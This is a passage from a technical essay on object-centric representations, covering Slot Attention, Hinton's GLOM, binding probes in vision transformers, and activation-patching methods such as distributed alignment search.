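2. Score how well each location i matches each slot j. One learned matrix turns the location's features into a key k_i, another turns the slot into a query q_j, and the score is m_ij = k_i · q_j / √D, where D is the length of these vectors.
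3. Divide each location among the slots with a softmax: a_ij = exp(m_ij) / Σ_l exp(m_il), where the sum runs over all the slots.
4. Give each slot an average of the features at all locations, weighted by its shares of them.
5. Compute each slot's new vector from its old one and this average, using a small recurrent network with the same weights for every slot. Return to step 2, for three rounds in total.

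In step 3, the slots compete for each location. If a location's scores for three slots are 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares sum to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Standard attention normalizes over locations instead, which removes this competition, and Locatello and colleagues found that this made the results much worse. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

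During training, a decoder redraws the image from the slots. It draws each slot separately, with the same weights, and produces a mask showing how much that slot contributes to each pixel. The network blends the drawings according to their masks, and training reduces the squared difference from the original image. Training uses no object labels, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes objects from patches of colour or regions of the image. Slots usually come to represent objects because that helps with the task, but in one training run on simple block shapes, they divided the images into stripes.

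### Which slot takes which object

Hinton noted that universal capsules create a symmetry-breaking problem, because the network has to assign each part to one of several identical capsules. He recalled being put off by this problem when Adam Kosiorek suggested universal capsules in 2019.

If three slots started with the same vector, each would get a third of every location, receive the same average of the whole image, and change in the same way. They would stay identical in every round. Random starting vectors make the slots different from the start. A slot that starts slightly closer to the cube's features takes slightly more of the cube, which makes it match the cube better in the next round. But slots can become similar again after an update, and the procedure then has difficulty separating them, according to *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023).

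Chance therefore decides which slot holds which object. Locatello and colleagues proved that reordering the starting vectors reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Take a scene with a cube, a ball and a cylinder, and slots of only two numbers each. A second run on the same image, with the same starting vectors in a different order, might give this:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
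|---|---|---|---|
| First run | cube (0.9, 0.1) | ball (0.2, 0.8) | cylinder (0.6, 0.6) |
| Second run | cylinder (0.6, 0.6) | cube (0.9, 0.1) | ball (0.2, 0.8) |

Both runs produce the same reconstruction because the decoder treats all slots alike. But comparing the runs slot by slot gives squared distances of 0.34, 0.98 and 0.20, as if the whole scene had changed. Averaging slot 2 over the two runs gives (0.55, 0.45), which represents neither the ball nor the cube. A probe trained on slot 2 across many images would have the same problem, because the slot would represent different objects in different images.

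So "slot 2" has no fixed meaning across images, and researchers have to match slots before comparing or scoring them. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch without trying every possible order (3,628,800 for ten slots). In the example, it would pair cube with cube and so on, for a total mismatch of zero. Choosing the best pairing also raises the scores of slots unrelated to the objects, so researchers need to compare a matched score with a baseline matched in the same way.

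Sequences of images allow a simpler remedy. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) initializes the slots for each frame from those of the previous frame, which makes each slot more likely to represent the same object throughout an episode.

Fixing the order of the slots would make them easier to read, but it seems to hurt learning. Locatello and colleagues tried a network that outputs its slots in a fixed order, and it scored 60.4%, compared with 98.8% for Slot Attention on the same test. That network also lacked the repeated competition, so order alone doesn't explain the gap. In a closer comparison, they kept Slot Attention but gave each slot its own learned starting distribution. This helped slightly when they trained the network on labelled object properties and hurt when they trained it without labels. They also couldn't add slots later. With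 interchangeable slots, a network trained on scenes of up to six objects still worked well on scenes of up to ten when given more slots.

### How well slots find objects

The 98.8% is an adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often the predicted and true groupings agree on whether two pixels belong together, scaled so that random grouping scores 0 and perfect grouping scores 100%. The order of the slots doesn't affect the score because ARI compares only the groupings. Most researchers leave out the background and call the result FG-ARI, for "foreground".

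Locatello and colleagues' network scored 98.8% on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated images of up to six simple solids, and 91.3% on flat coloured shapes. It didn't depend entirely on colour, since it scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, but it scored only 69.4% on white shapes against a black background.

Natural images are much harder. DINOSAUR, a widely used slot model, handles them by reconstructing the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels. Researchers often evaluate such models with mean best overlap (mBO). For each true object, they take the predicted mask that fits it best, divide the area the two share by the total area they cover, and average the results.

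Several slots often split one object between them. To address this, *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that merges slots whose attention maps overlap heavily. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, it raised DINOSAUR's mBO for individual objects from 44.0 to 47.8. Another recent model, *Slot-RAE* (2026), is competitive with a strong version of DINOSAUR on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, a larger photograph collection, though it was not designed mainly to set a new record in finding objects.

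Chatzisavvas and colleagues left FG-ARI out of their main results because it favours models that lump objects together. To show how misleading it can be, they cited one dataset where merging doubled the score from 32 to 64.

The two measures also diverge in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares slot models with models built for segmentation, the task of outlining things in images. The test scenes show realistic scanned objects on detailed backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

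| Model | Type | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | Slots | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slots | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Segmentation | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On MOVi-E, the better slot model scored 71.1 on FG-ARI but only 29.9 on mBO. It mostly kept each object's pixels together, but its masks fit the objects badly, and FG-ARI ignores spill onto the background. The segmentation models did far better without training on these datasets.

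Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the field had largely achieved its goal of separate object representations by other means, since a segmentation model can cut each object out of an image and an image encoder can then encode it separately. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 83.6% with no masks, 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% with HQES's. Those gains depended on using the correct answer to choose which mask held the bird. When the mask was chosen without the answer, accuracy fell to 83.8% and 86.8% respectively.

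This is a strong case against slots for anyone who only wants to find the objects in an image. HQES needed 151,000 training images with annotated masks, whereas slots learn without masks, but Rubinstein and colleagues see little reason to insist on unsupervised learning when models like HQES are available. The case is weaker for someone trying to read a network's internal structure, because a separate segmentation model shows where the objects are but not how another network has divided up the scene.

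### When slots provably recover the objects

Good masks don't guarantee that each slot's vector describes one object. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that under certain conditions it must. They suppose that an unknown process f produces each image x from K vectors, one for each object: x = f(z_1, …, z_K). The theorem makes three assumptions about this process:

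- **Invertibility.** The process is smooth, and the image determines all the object vectors.
- **Compositionality.** Each pixel depends on at most one object, though which one can vary from scene to scene.
- **Irreducibility.** Nobody can split an object's pixels into two groups that share no information. Formally, count the independent ways each group can change when the object's vector changes slightly. The counts for the two groups must add up to more than the count for the whole object.

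A two-coloured ball illustrates irreducibility. Suppose its vector holds its horizontal position and the colours of its left and right halves. Each half depends on two numbers, its colour and the shared position, so describing the halves separately takes 2 + 2 = 4 numbers, while describing them together takes only 3. If the halves moved independently, describing them together would also take 4 numbers, and the theory would count them as two objects.

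According to the theorem, if a model's encoder is smooth and invertible and its decoder is also compositional, each slot contains exactly one object. In symbols, ẑ_j = h_k(z_k), where ẑ_j is the model's slot, z_k is the true object vector and h_k is an invertible function.

The proof works by counting how many numbers a slot needs. With two of these balls and a model with two slots of three numbers each, a slot that held half of each ball would need four numbers but have room for only three. Some of the information would have to go in the other slot, so some pixels would depend on both slots, which would violate compositionality. The argument doesn't require objects to occur independently, so it still holds if cups usually appear with tables.

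Real images don't always satisfy the assumptions. A pixel can depend on two objects when one partly hides the other, or when there is glass or a reflection. Interchangeable slots also violate the assumptions, because swapping two slots leaves the image unchanged, so the image can't determine their order. Brady and colleagues expected that the theorem could be adapted to this case, but left it for later. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the result to training scenes that include only some of the possible combinations of objects, and adds conditions under which the model also handles new combinations.

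Brady and colleagues also tested Slot Attention and two other models on images of two to four simple shapes. The models that reconstructed images more accurately and had more nearly compositional decoders generally recovered the objects better. But the theorem requires slots with no spare dimensions, and each of these slots had 16 dimensions for a shape with five properties. Some of the extra dimensions held information about other objects, which presumably did not affect the decoder's output. A probe might therefore find the ball's colour in the cube's slot even though the masks were clean.

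### What a slot's vector means

Even when the theorem applies, the function h_k can mix an object's properties in any smooth, invertible way. The cube's colour and size can therefore both be recovered from its slot, but no particular number in the slot has to represent colour.

In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) looked for a simpler arrangement, in which a slot is a sum of contributions from attributes such as colour and shape. If this holds, a single direction leads from red to blue for every object, and adding it to a red cube's slot should give a blue cube when decoded. They tested this by adding and subtracting slot vectors to edit objects.

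They also proved that a model can recover the separate attributes, but only once the slots are fixed and further conditions are met. One condition is that the number of values an attribute can take must not equal the product of the numbers for two others. This rules out six colours with three shapes and two sizes, because shape and size also have six possible combinations. The proof leaves the order of the attributes open, so someone still has to find out which one is colour.

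Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, used people's labels for the objects in images to give slots meaning. Their method turns each object's label, such as "chair" with its bounding box, into a vector, and maps these vectors and the slots into a shared space. It matches each label to the slot that has the largest dot product with it, then adds up these products to score how well the labels fit the image. Training raises the score for correct pairs of images and labels relative to mismatched pairs.

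The usual alternative is to match slots and objects one to one and train each slot to predict its object's properties. On COCO, this lowered the class-level mBO, which compares masks with whole categories of object, from 26.5 to 19.6, while Neural Slot Interpreters raised it to 32.1. Neural Slot Interpreters were also better at finding the right labels for an image than a small predictor trained on frozen slots, which is in effect a probe. Labels are expensive to collect, but Neural Slot Interpreters still performed well with a tenth of the COCO training data.

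Dedhia and Jha trained the slots and the labelling together, which changed the slots, so the labels don't show what an ordinary slot network had already learned. Their method allows several labels to share a slot, and in one photograph a single slot received the labels for several bowls and a spoon. On COCO, the score for individual objects rose only from 27.2 to 28.1, much less than the score for categories. Dedhia and Jha attribute the difference to labels sharing slots, which encourages slots to represent broader categories. The method also assigns every label to some slot, even if no slot has captured the object, so a label doesn't prove that its slot represents the object.

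## GLOM and vision transformers: reading a scene from matching vectors

When slots are interchangeable, each object is assigned to a slot by chance. Hinton's GLOM avoids this symmetry-breaking problem by permanently giving every location in the image its own universal capsules. Every location that a nose occupies has its own copy of the nose's vector, so an observer can find the nose by looking for matching vectors. Hinton opens the 2021 paper by warning that it "does not describe a working system".

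### Columns and levels

GLOM divides the image into a grid of locations, which can be single pixels or larger patches. Each location has a column, a stack of vectors that describe the same spot at different levels of the part-whole hierarchy. In a picture of a person, one column might hold vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and the whole person. Hinton considered about five levels reasonable.

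Two small networks connect each pair of neighbouring levels, with the same weights in every column. The bottom-up network takes the vector of a part and predicts the vector of the whole. The top-down network takes the vector of the whole and a location, and predicts the vector of the part at that location. The same face vector therefore gives a nose vector at one location and a mouth vector at another.

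GLOM treats a still image as a series of identical frames. At each step it replaces every vector with a weighted average of four contributions:

1. the bottom-up network's prediction from the level below, at the same location
2. the top-down network's prediction from the level above, at the same location
3. the vector's own previous value
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, weighted by attention.

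Only the fourth contribution carries information between columns. The weight that location x gives to location y is

w_xy = exp(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x · L_z)

Here L_x is the vector at location x on level L, the sum runs over all the locations that x attends to, and β controls how strongly the average favours close matches. Like Slot Attention, a standard transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them. GLOM compares and averages the vectors directly, so this step has no learned parameters.

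Such a simple step can be enough because attention only has to compare predictions of the whole. The network predicts a face from a possible mouth and separately from a possible nose, much as capsules vote for a whole, and the two predictions can then be matched. This avoids having to search for a nose at the right distance and angle from the mouth.

### One attention update, worked through

In a simple example, three locations lie on an eye, a mouth and the wall behind them. Their face-level vectors have two numbers each, and β is 3. The eye's vector is (1, 0) and the mouth's is (0.8, 0.6), so these two already roughly match. The wall's vector is (−0.6, 0.8).

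The eye's dot products with the eye, mouth and wall are 1, 0.8 and −0.6. Multiplying by 3 and taking exponentials gives 20.09, 11.02 and 0.17, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.642, 0.352 and 0.005. The eye's new average is

0.642 × (1, 0) + 0.352 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.005 × (−0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.92, 0.22)

Doing the same for the other two locations, and then repeating the whole step, gives these vectors:

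| | Eye | Mouth | Wall | Distance from eye to mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.63 |
| After one update | (0.92, 0.22) | (0.83, 0.40) | (−0.52, 0.78) | 0.21 |
| After two updates | (0.86, 0.31) | (0.84, 0.32) | (−0.42, 0.75) | 0.02 |

The eye and the mouth now hold nearly the same vector. Hinton calls a set of locations like this an island.

The wall's vector has also moved a little towards the other two. Every weight in the formula is positive, so if GLOM only averaged, all three vectors would eventually become the same. The other contributions have to prevent this, mainly the bottom-up predictions, which keep pulling the wall's vector back towards one that matches the wall's appearance.

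Training carries a similar risk. Hinton suggested training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with extra terms that reward agreement between each new vector and the bottom-up and top-down predictions. A network can satisfy a simple reward for similarity by making all its vectors tiny, which is one form of collapse. He hoped GLOM would largely escape this because each location's vector only has to resemble selected others, so those vectors can match almost perfectly without collapsing. If it didn't, training would also need negative examples, which are pairs of vectors that should stay apart.

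### A parse tree without reserved units

Islands at higher levels should be larger. Here is a picture of a person at five locations, with each letter standing for one vector:

| Level | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Location 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | P | P | P | P | P |
| Part | F | F | F | H | H |
| Sub-part | E | N | N | T | G |

The seven islands are the nodes of a parse tree. The person (P) consists of a face (F) and a hand (H), the face of an eye (E) and a nose (N), and the hand of a thumb (T) and a finger (G). To find out what the nose belongs to, an observer looks one level up at either of the nose's locations and finds F. To list the parts of the face, the observer looks one level down at all the locations that hold F.

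If the next image contains a car, the same columns will hold different vectors, with different boundaries between them. GLOM therefore doesn't need capsules reserved for eyes or hands. A conventional program would give each node of the tree a memory address unrelated to the node's content. GLOM instead identifies each node by its shared vector, and similar parts get similar vectors.

An island can be in separate pieces, because only the vectors have to match. A dog standing behind a lamp post can still be one island. Two identical cups in different places can be separate islands, because an object's vector also includes its pose.

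### Mixed units, matching vectors

Hinton expected single units in such a system to be hard to interpret because the system must represent uncertainty. For example, a diagonal line could be the side of a tilted square or of an upright diamond. If "square", "diamond", "tilted" and "upright" each had a separate unit, representing both possibilities would activate all four without showing which shape goes with which orientation. This is the binding problem. To keep the two possibilities distinct, units must respond to combinations of identity and pose.

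Hinton sketched a code that can do this. Each unit corresponds to a bump over the space of possible wholes, and its activity scales the height of that bump. The sum of the scaled bumps is the logarithm of a probability distribution. When two parts contribute to the same units, their contributions add. This multiplies the two distributions, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence. The drawback is that no unit stands for "face" or for "30 degrees". He called it an open problem whether an observer could work out what space the units cover and what each one responds to.

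An observer can find islands by checking whether two locations have nearly the same list of activities, without needing to know what any unit does.

The argument seems right for exact matches, but real networks produce near-matches, so the observer needs a threshold. Suppose a location on the edge of a face holds the average of the face's vector and the wall's vector. Hinton intended such blends to represent uncertainty while GLOM settles. If the face and wall vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0, the blend has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. With a threshold of 0.7, the edge matches both, and an observer who links matching neighbours would join the face to the wall.

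The choice of threshold also depends on whether the network uses the similarity being measured. As the cup and bowl example showed, the cosine between two vectors can change a great deal without changing a network's output. GLOM avoids this problem because its attention step uses the plain dot products between vectors, so changing those products would change its behaviour. Ordinary transformers compare vectors only after multiplying them by learned matrices, which could compensate for much of such a change. Plain similarity is therefore a more reliable guide in GLOM than in an ordinary transformer.

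An island shows only that its locations belong together. An observer can't tell from the row F, F, F, H, H that F represents a face. To find that out, the observer has to train a probe, compare F with vectors from labelled images, or run the top-down networks to see which parts F predicts. The observer would also need an intervention to learn whether the network's output depends on the island.

Hinton acknowledged several disadvantages of GLOM. The most important for reading the network is that knowledge of an object's shape is spread through the bottom-up and top-down networks instead of being stored in one capsule. An observer who sees that GLOM has grouped an eye and a mouth into a face therefore has no obvious place to look for the reason.

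Every column also needs its own copy of these networks. A computer can reuse the same weights, but a brain would need a great many synapses and would have to learn the same things separately at each location, unless columns could train one another. Because each location holds at most one thing per level, GLOM can't represent a window and the reflection in it at the same time.

### Attempts to build it

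In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) turned GLOM into an image classifier called Agglomerator. A small convolutional network first reduces a 32 × 32 image to an 8 × 8 grid, and each grid position gets a column of three levels with 128 numbers per level. Agglomerator then applies GLOM's four-part update six times, with learned weights for the four contributions. The first phase of training uses class labels to pull the representations of same-class images together and push others apart, and the second trains a classifier on the resulting representations.

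Below are the percentages of test images that it and three other networks misclassified. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys, Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An asterisk marks networks that were first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

| Network | SmallNORB | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Weights (millions) |
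|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerator | 0.01 | 0.30 | 7.43 | 11.15 | 40.97 | 72 |
| 2017 capsule network | 2.70 | 0.25 | 6.38 | 10.6 | 82.00 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-110 (convolutional) | – | 2.10 | 5.10 | 6.41* | 27.76* | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | – | – | – | 0.85* | 6.75* | 632 |

Agglomerator did far better than the capsule network on 100 classes, which fits the argument against reserving each capsule for one kind of thing. But it had ten times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coding scheme.

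The evidence for islands is a set of pictures. Garau and colleagues trained a version with five levels, reduced each vector to a two-dimensional arrow, and drew the arrows for a few images. At the lowest level, neighbouring arrows mostly differ. At the middle levels, they form patches that seem to follow parts of an aeroplane, and at the top level they form two islands, the object and the background. These two islands differ only slightly, so an observer would need a well-chosen threshold to separate them. The researchers attribute the small difference to the training task, since a classifier needs only one answer for the whole image.

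They didn't measure how often the islands coincide with real parts. They describe attention as key to the islands, but removing attention between columns hardly changed the network's accuracy. After 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the error was 12.8% for the full network and 12.7% for the version without it. If attention is key to the islands, these results suggest that the islands made the network easier to look at but not more accurate.

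In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a much simpler version of GLOM, called eGLOM, to test its central idea. Each object consists of five ellipses, and the network receives the exact position, rotation and scale of each ellipse rather than pixels. A single ellipse could be almost any part of a face or a sheep, so only the arrangement of all five shows which object it is. The network has one level for ellipses and one for whole objects, and was trained on 500,000 examples.

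eGLOM could recognize a single object in an image without attention, but it needed attention when there were two. With attention, it succeeded even when the two objects overlapped heavily. It also succeeded with twenty kinds of randomly generated object, so the result isn't specific to faces and sheep. All the locations of one object ended up with very similar vectors, even when the researchers added strong noise to the ellipses.

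This is the best evidence that GLOM's way of forming islands can work, but the task leaves out two difficulties. The network starts with perfectly separated parts, and finding parts seemed to be the weakest step in capsule networks. Training also supplies the correct kind and pose of the whole object at every ellipse. The five ellipses of one sheep share a target, so this comes close to training the network directly to form islands, and a further term in the training objective explicitly rewards them.

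Later work has had trouble without that help. *FedPartWhole* (2024) describes a more efficient first phase of training for Agglomerator, in which the network imitates one that is already trained. Modi and Rawat (2024), in *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, also trained their network by imitation. It processes the patches of an image one at a time, in any order, and learns from a single vector that an existing model produces for the image. They presented the network as the first empirical support for GLOM's idea that a percept is a field, a function that gives a vector for any location.

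Two years later, *Modern GLOM*, by the same researchers, reported that the earlier model's internal vectors collapsed when they trained it to classify images, and that attempts to outline objects with it failed completely. The paper proposes a new version that keeps the vectors of parts and wholes at a fixed angle to each other, because two levels that hold the same vector can't represent a hierarchy. It shows one face divided into five levels, from fine to coarse, and leaves the measurements to a later paper.

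Researchers disagree about whether anyone has built GLOM. Garau and colleagues call their Agglomerator a working system, but in 2023 Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote that GLOM "has not been implemented yet", and *Modern GLOM* still describes an implementation as elusive. Agglomerator has GLOM's columns, levels and update rule, but nobody seems to have shown a network that learns from ordinary images to form nested islands that match the true parts and wholes in a measured test.

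### Do ordinary vision transformers form such groups?

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one vector for each patch. In every layer, attention passes information between patches. The model resembles GLOM with a single level, more flexible attention and no mechanism that encourages islands of matching vectors. If patches of the same object still developed related vectors, part of Hinton's prediction might apply to networks that people already use.

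Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with probes that take the vectors x and y of two patches and estimate the probability that both belong to the same object. The patches came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The simplest probe was linear:

p = σ(W x + W y + b)

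Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The most successful probe was quadratic:

p = σ((W₁ x) · (W₂ y) + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ pick out certain directions, and the dot product compares the two vectors along them. W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so a match along the corresponding directions counts against the two patches being the same object.

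The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one. However the network works, a linear probe can't do this task well. It only adds up one score per patch, so it can't accept pairs from within each of two objects and also reject mixed pairs, for the same reason that a single unit couldn't pick out red squares and blue circles. Li and colleagues took the gap between the probes as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form, but the linear probe's failure isn't evidence of that.

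A quadratic probe that could only compare each unit's value in one patch with the same unit's value in another did worse than one that could use any direction, which suggests that the information is spread over many units. Probes that first assigned each patch to a class or a particular object and then compared the assignments also did worse than probes that compared the vectors directly.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each network's best layer and the depth of that layer, from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

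| Network | How it was trained | Accuracy (%) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | To give consistent outputs for different views of an image | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | To predict ImageNet's class labels | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | To match images with their captions | 82.9 | 0.65 |
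| MAE ViT-L | To fill in hidden patches | 76.3 | 0.13 |

The large DINOv2 network's errors are about a third of the baseline's, while the MAE network is barely better than the baseline. So a transformer architecture isn't enough to produce the grouping, and the kind of training matters. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because CLIP had to process each image in smaller crops, and patches in different crops can't exchange information.

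MAE's result casts some doubt on GLOM, because Hinton suggested training it on the same task, filling in missing regions. He expected the task to favour recognizing familiar objects if the missing regions were large enough. The result doesn't refute him, because his design adds rewards for agreement that MAE lacks, but it suggests that GLOM would depend heavily on those rewards.

The study also shows that a transformer is far from having islands that are easy to see. Li and colleagues tried a rule that calls two patches the same object if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold, and it was right only 77.16% of the time. Cosines and dot products also did worse than the quadratic probe. To reach 90%, an observer has to learn which directions to compare, using images in which people have already marked the objects, rather than just look for matching vectors without knowing anything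 about the units.

### Whether the network uses the grouping

Li and colleagues then treated each patch's vector as the sum of a "feature" part and a "binding" part, and used the probe's matrix to extract the binding part. In layer 18 of the large DINOv2 network, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image, then retrained a simple read-out to outline either object classes or individual objects. They scored the outlines by how much they overlapped with the true outlines.

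| Intervention | Overlap for classes (%) | Overlap for individual objects (%) | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Shuffle half the binding parts | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| Shuffle all the binding parts | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Move each binding part halfway to its object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replace each binding part with its object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

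Shuffling made the outlines worse and raised the loss on the network's original training task, which suggests that the network uses the extracted part. However, shuffling another equally large part of the vectors might do similar damage, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The two averaging interventions use the true outlines, so they give the read-out part of the answer. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

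They also checked whether the network's attention follows the grouping. In the middle layers, pairs of patches with higher probe scores did get more attention in the next layer, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20. Attention serves many other purposes, so we would expect a weak correlation even if the network uses the signal.

### Identical cars and large objects

A network that recognized only classes of objects could still pass many of these tests, because patches from different objects usually also belong to different classes. Li and colleagues therefore made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it mostly separated the individual objects, including the identical cars. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

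Position information makes the separation possible, because attention provably can't distinguish two identical patches without it. The positions of patches became harder to decode late in the network, at about the point where the representations of the two cars merged.

This complicates another of their findings. They compared four copies of one car, patch by patch, and found that the differences between the copies formed separate clusters along just three directions. They interpreted the clusters as a compact code for which object a patch belongs to. But every patch of the second car is the same distance in the image from the matching patch of the first, so a plain code for position could produce the same clusters.

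Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked more closely at how position affects the signal. He took pairs of patches from the same object and measured how the probe's average probability of "same" changed with the distance d between them. It fell steadily and then levelled off, following

P = a exp(−d/λ) + c

where λ is the distance scale of the fall and c is the level at which it stops. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability for the largest objects fell from 0.74 for patches less than three patch-widths apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 apart. Objects of different sizes gave almost the same curve. The drop varied with the type of probe, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3, but it appeared with all three types, and again on the COCO photographs and in CLIP. MAE had almost no signal to measure.

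The two ends of a bus would match as well as two neighbouring patches in a GLOM island, but not in these transformers. In Singal's tests, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. High overall accuracy can hide this drop, because most same-object pairs in a typical image are close together.

Singal points out that some of the decline is to be expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. This makes the level c harder to explain, and he traces it to class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after he matched the pairs for distance or object size. Comparing the vectors by cosine alone gave a gap of only 4.8 to 6 points. So when a probe links two distant patches, it may be detecting that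 both are parts of cars, not that they are parts of the same car.

There is even less evidence for nested parts and wholes. Singal found that the probe links a handle to its mug as readily as it links two patches of the mug. He had trained it to group whole objects, though, so another probe might still separate the handle. *Modern GLOM* cites earlier work that found islands of agreement inside a transformer trained to recognize what happens in videos. But the paper also reports that its authors had built their 2024 machine on the assumption that a transformer's inner layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies, which "quickly proved to be wrong".

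## A network that compares pairs: looking for variables in units or in directions

Researchers can check a vision transformer's groupings against outlines that people have drawn, but nobody knows which intermediate steps such a network ought to compute. A small network with a simple task gives them a clearer target. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained one on a puzzle that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is four items, w, x, y and z, and the correct output is

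(w = x) = (y = z)

The network takes two pairs of items and must answer true if both pairs match or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each item is a random list of numbers. The network has three layers of ReLU neurons and made no errors, even on items it had never seen in training.

An obvious way to solve the puzzle is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. The hypothesis is that the network does this and stores "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" as intermediate variables. Other algorithms give the same answers, so the network's perfect score isn't evidence for this one. The network might compute only whether the first pair matches and do the rest in one step, or it might carry the first item along unchanged and do all the comparing at the end.

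### Swapping part of one run into another

Geiger and colleagues tested these possibilities with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies part of the activity from the source run into the base run, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the copied part holds a particular variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

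Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F). The correct output is false for both. If the copied part stores whether the first pair is equal, the base run now has two matching pairs, so the output should become true. If it stores the first item, the base in effect becomes (D, B, C, C), and the output should stay false. The output should also stay false if the swap only carries over the source's final answer.

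Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the output matches the hypothesis's prediction. On this task, swaps that have no effect score about 50%.

### Two units that share two variables

The older way to apply this test was to assign each variable to its own group of units, and to try many groups in search of the best. This assumes a place code for the variables. Geiger and colleagues used a network with two hidden units to show how the assumption can fail. The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

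h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes p and q.

If the base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1, then giving the base the source's value of p should make the output true.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
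| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base after the rotated swap | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Copying the first unit fails because part of p's effect goes through the second unit. The rotated swap first turns both vectors back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. In these coordinates, the first number is p and the second is q. Copying the source's first number into the base gives (1, 1). Turning this forward by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs true.

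Copying the first unit gives the predicted output in all but one of the 16 possible combinations of base and source, so a few successful swaps are weak evidence that a unit holds a variable.

### Learning the rotation

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. For one variable, the swap is

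h_new = R⁻¹ (P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

Here h_base and h_source are a layer's activity on the two inputs, and R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the reverse. R⁻¹ turns the result back into unit activities. Each further variable adds a term with its own source and coordinates.

The researcher chooses the hypothesis, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts R so that the outputs after swaps match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

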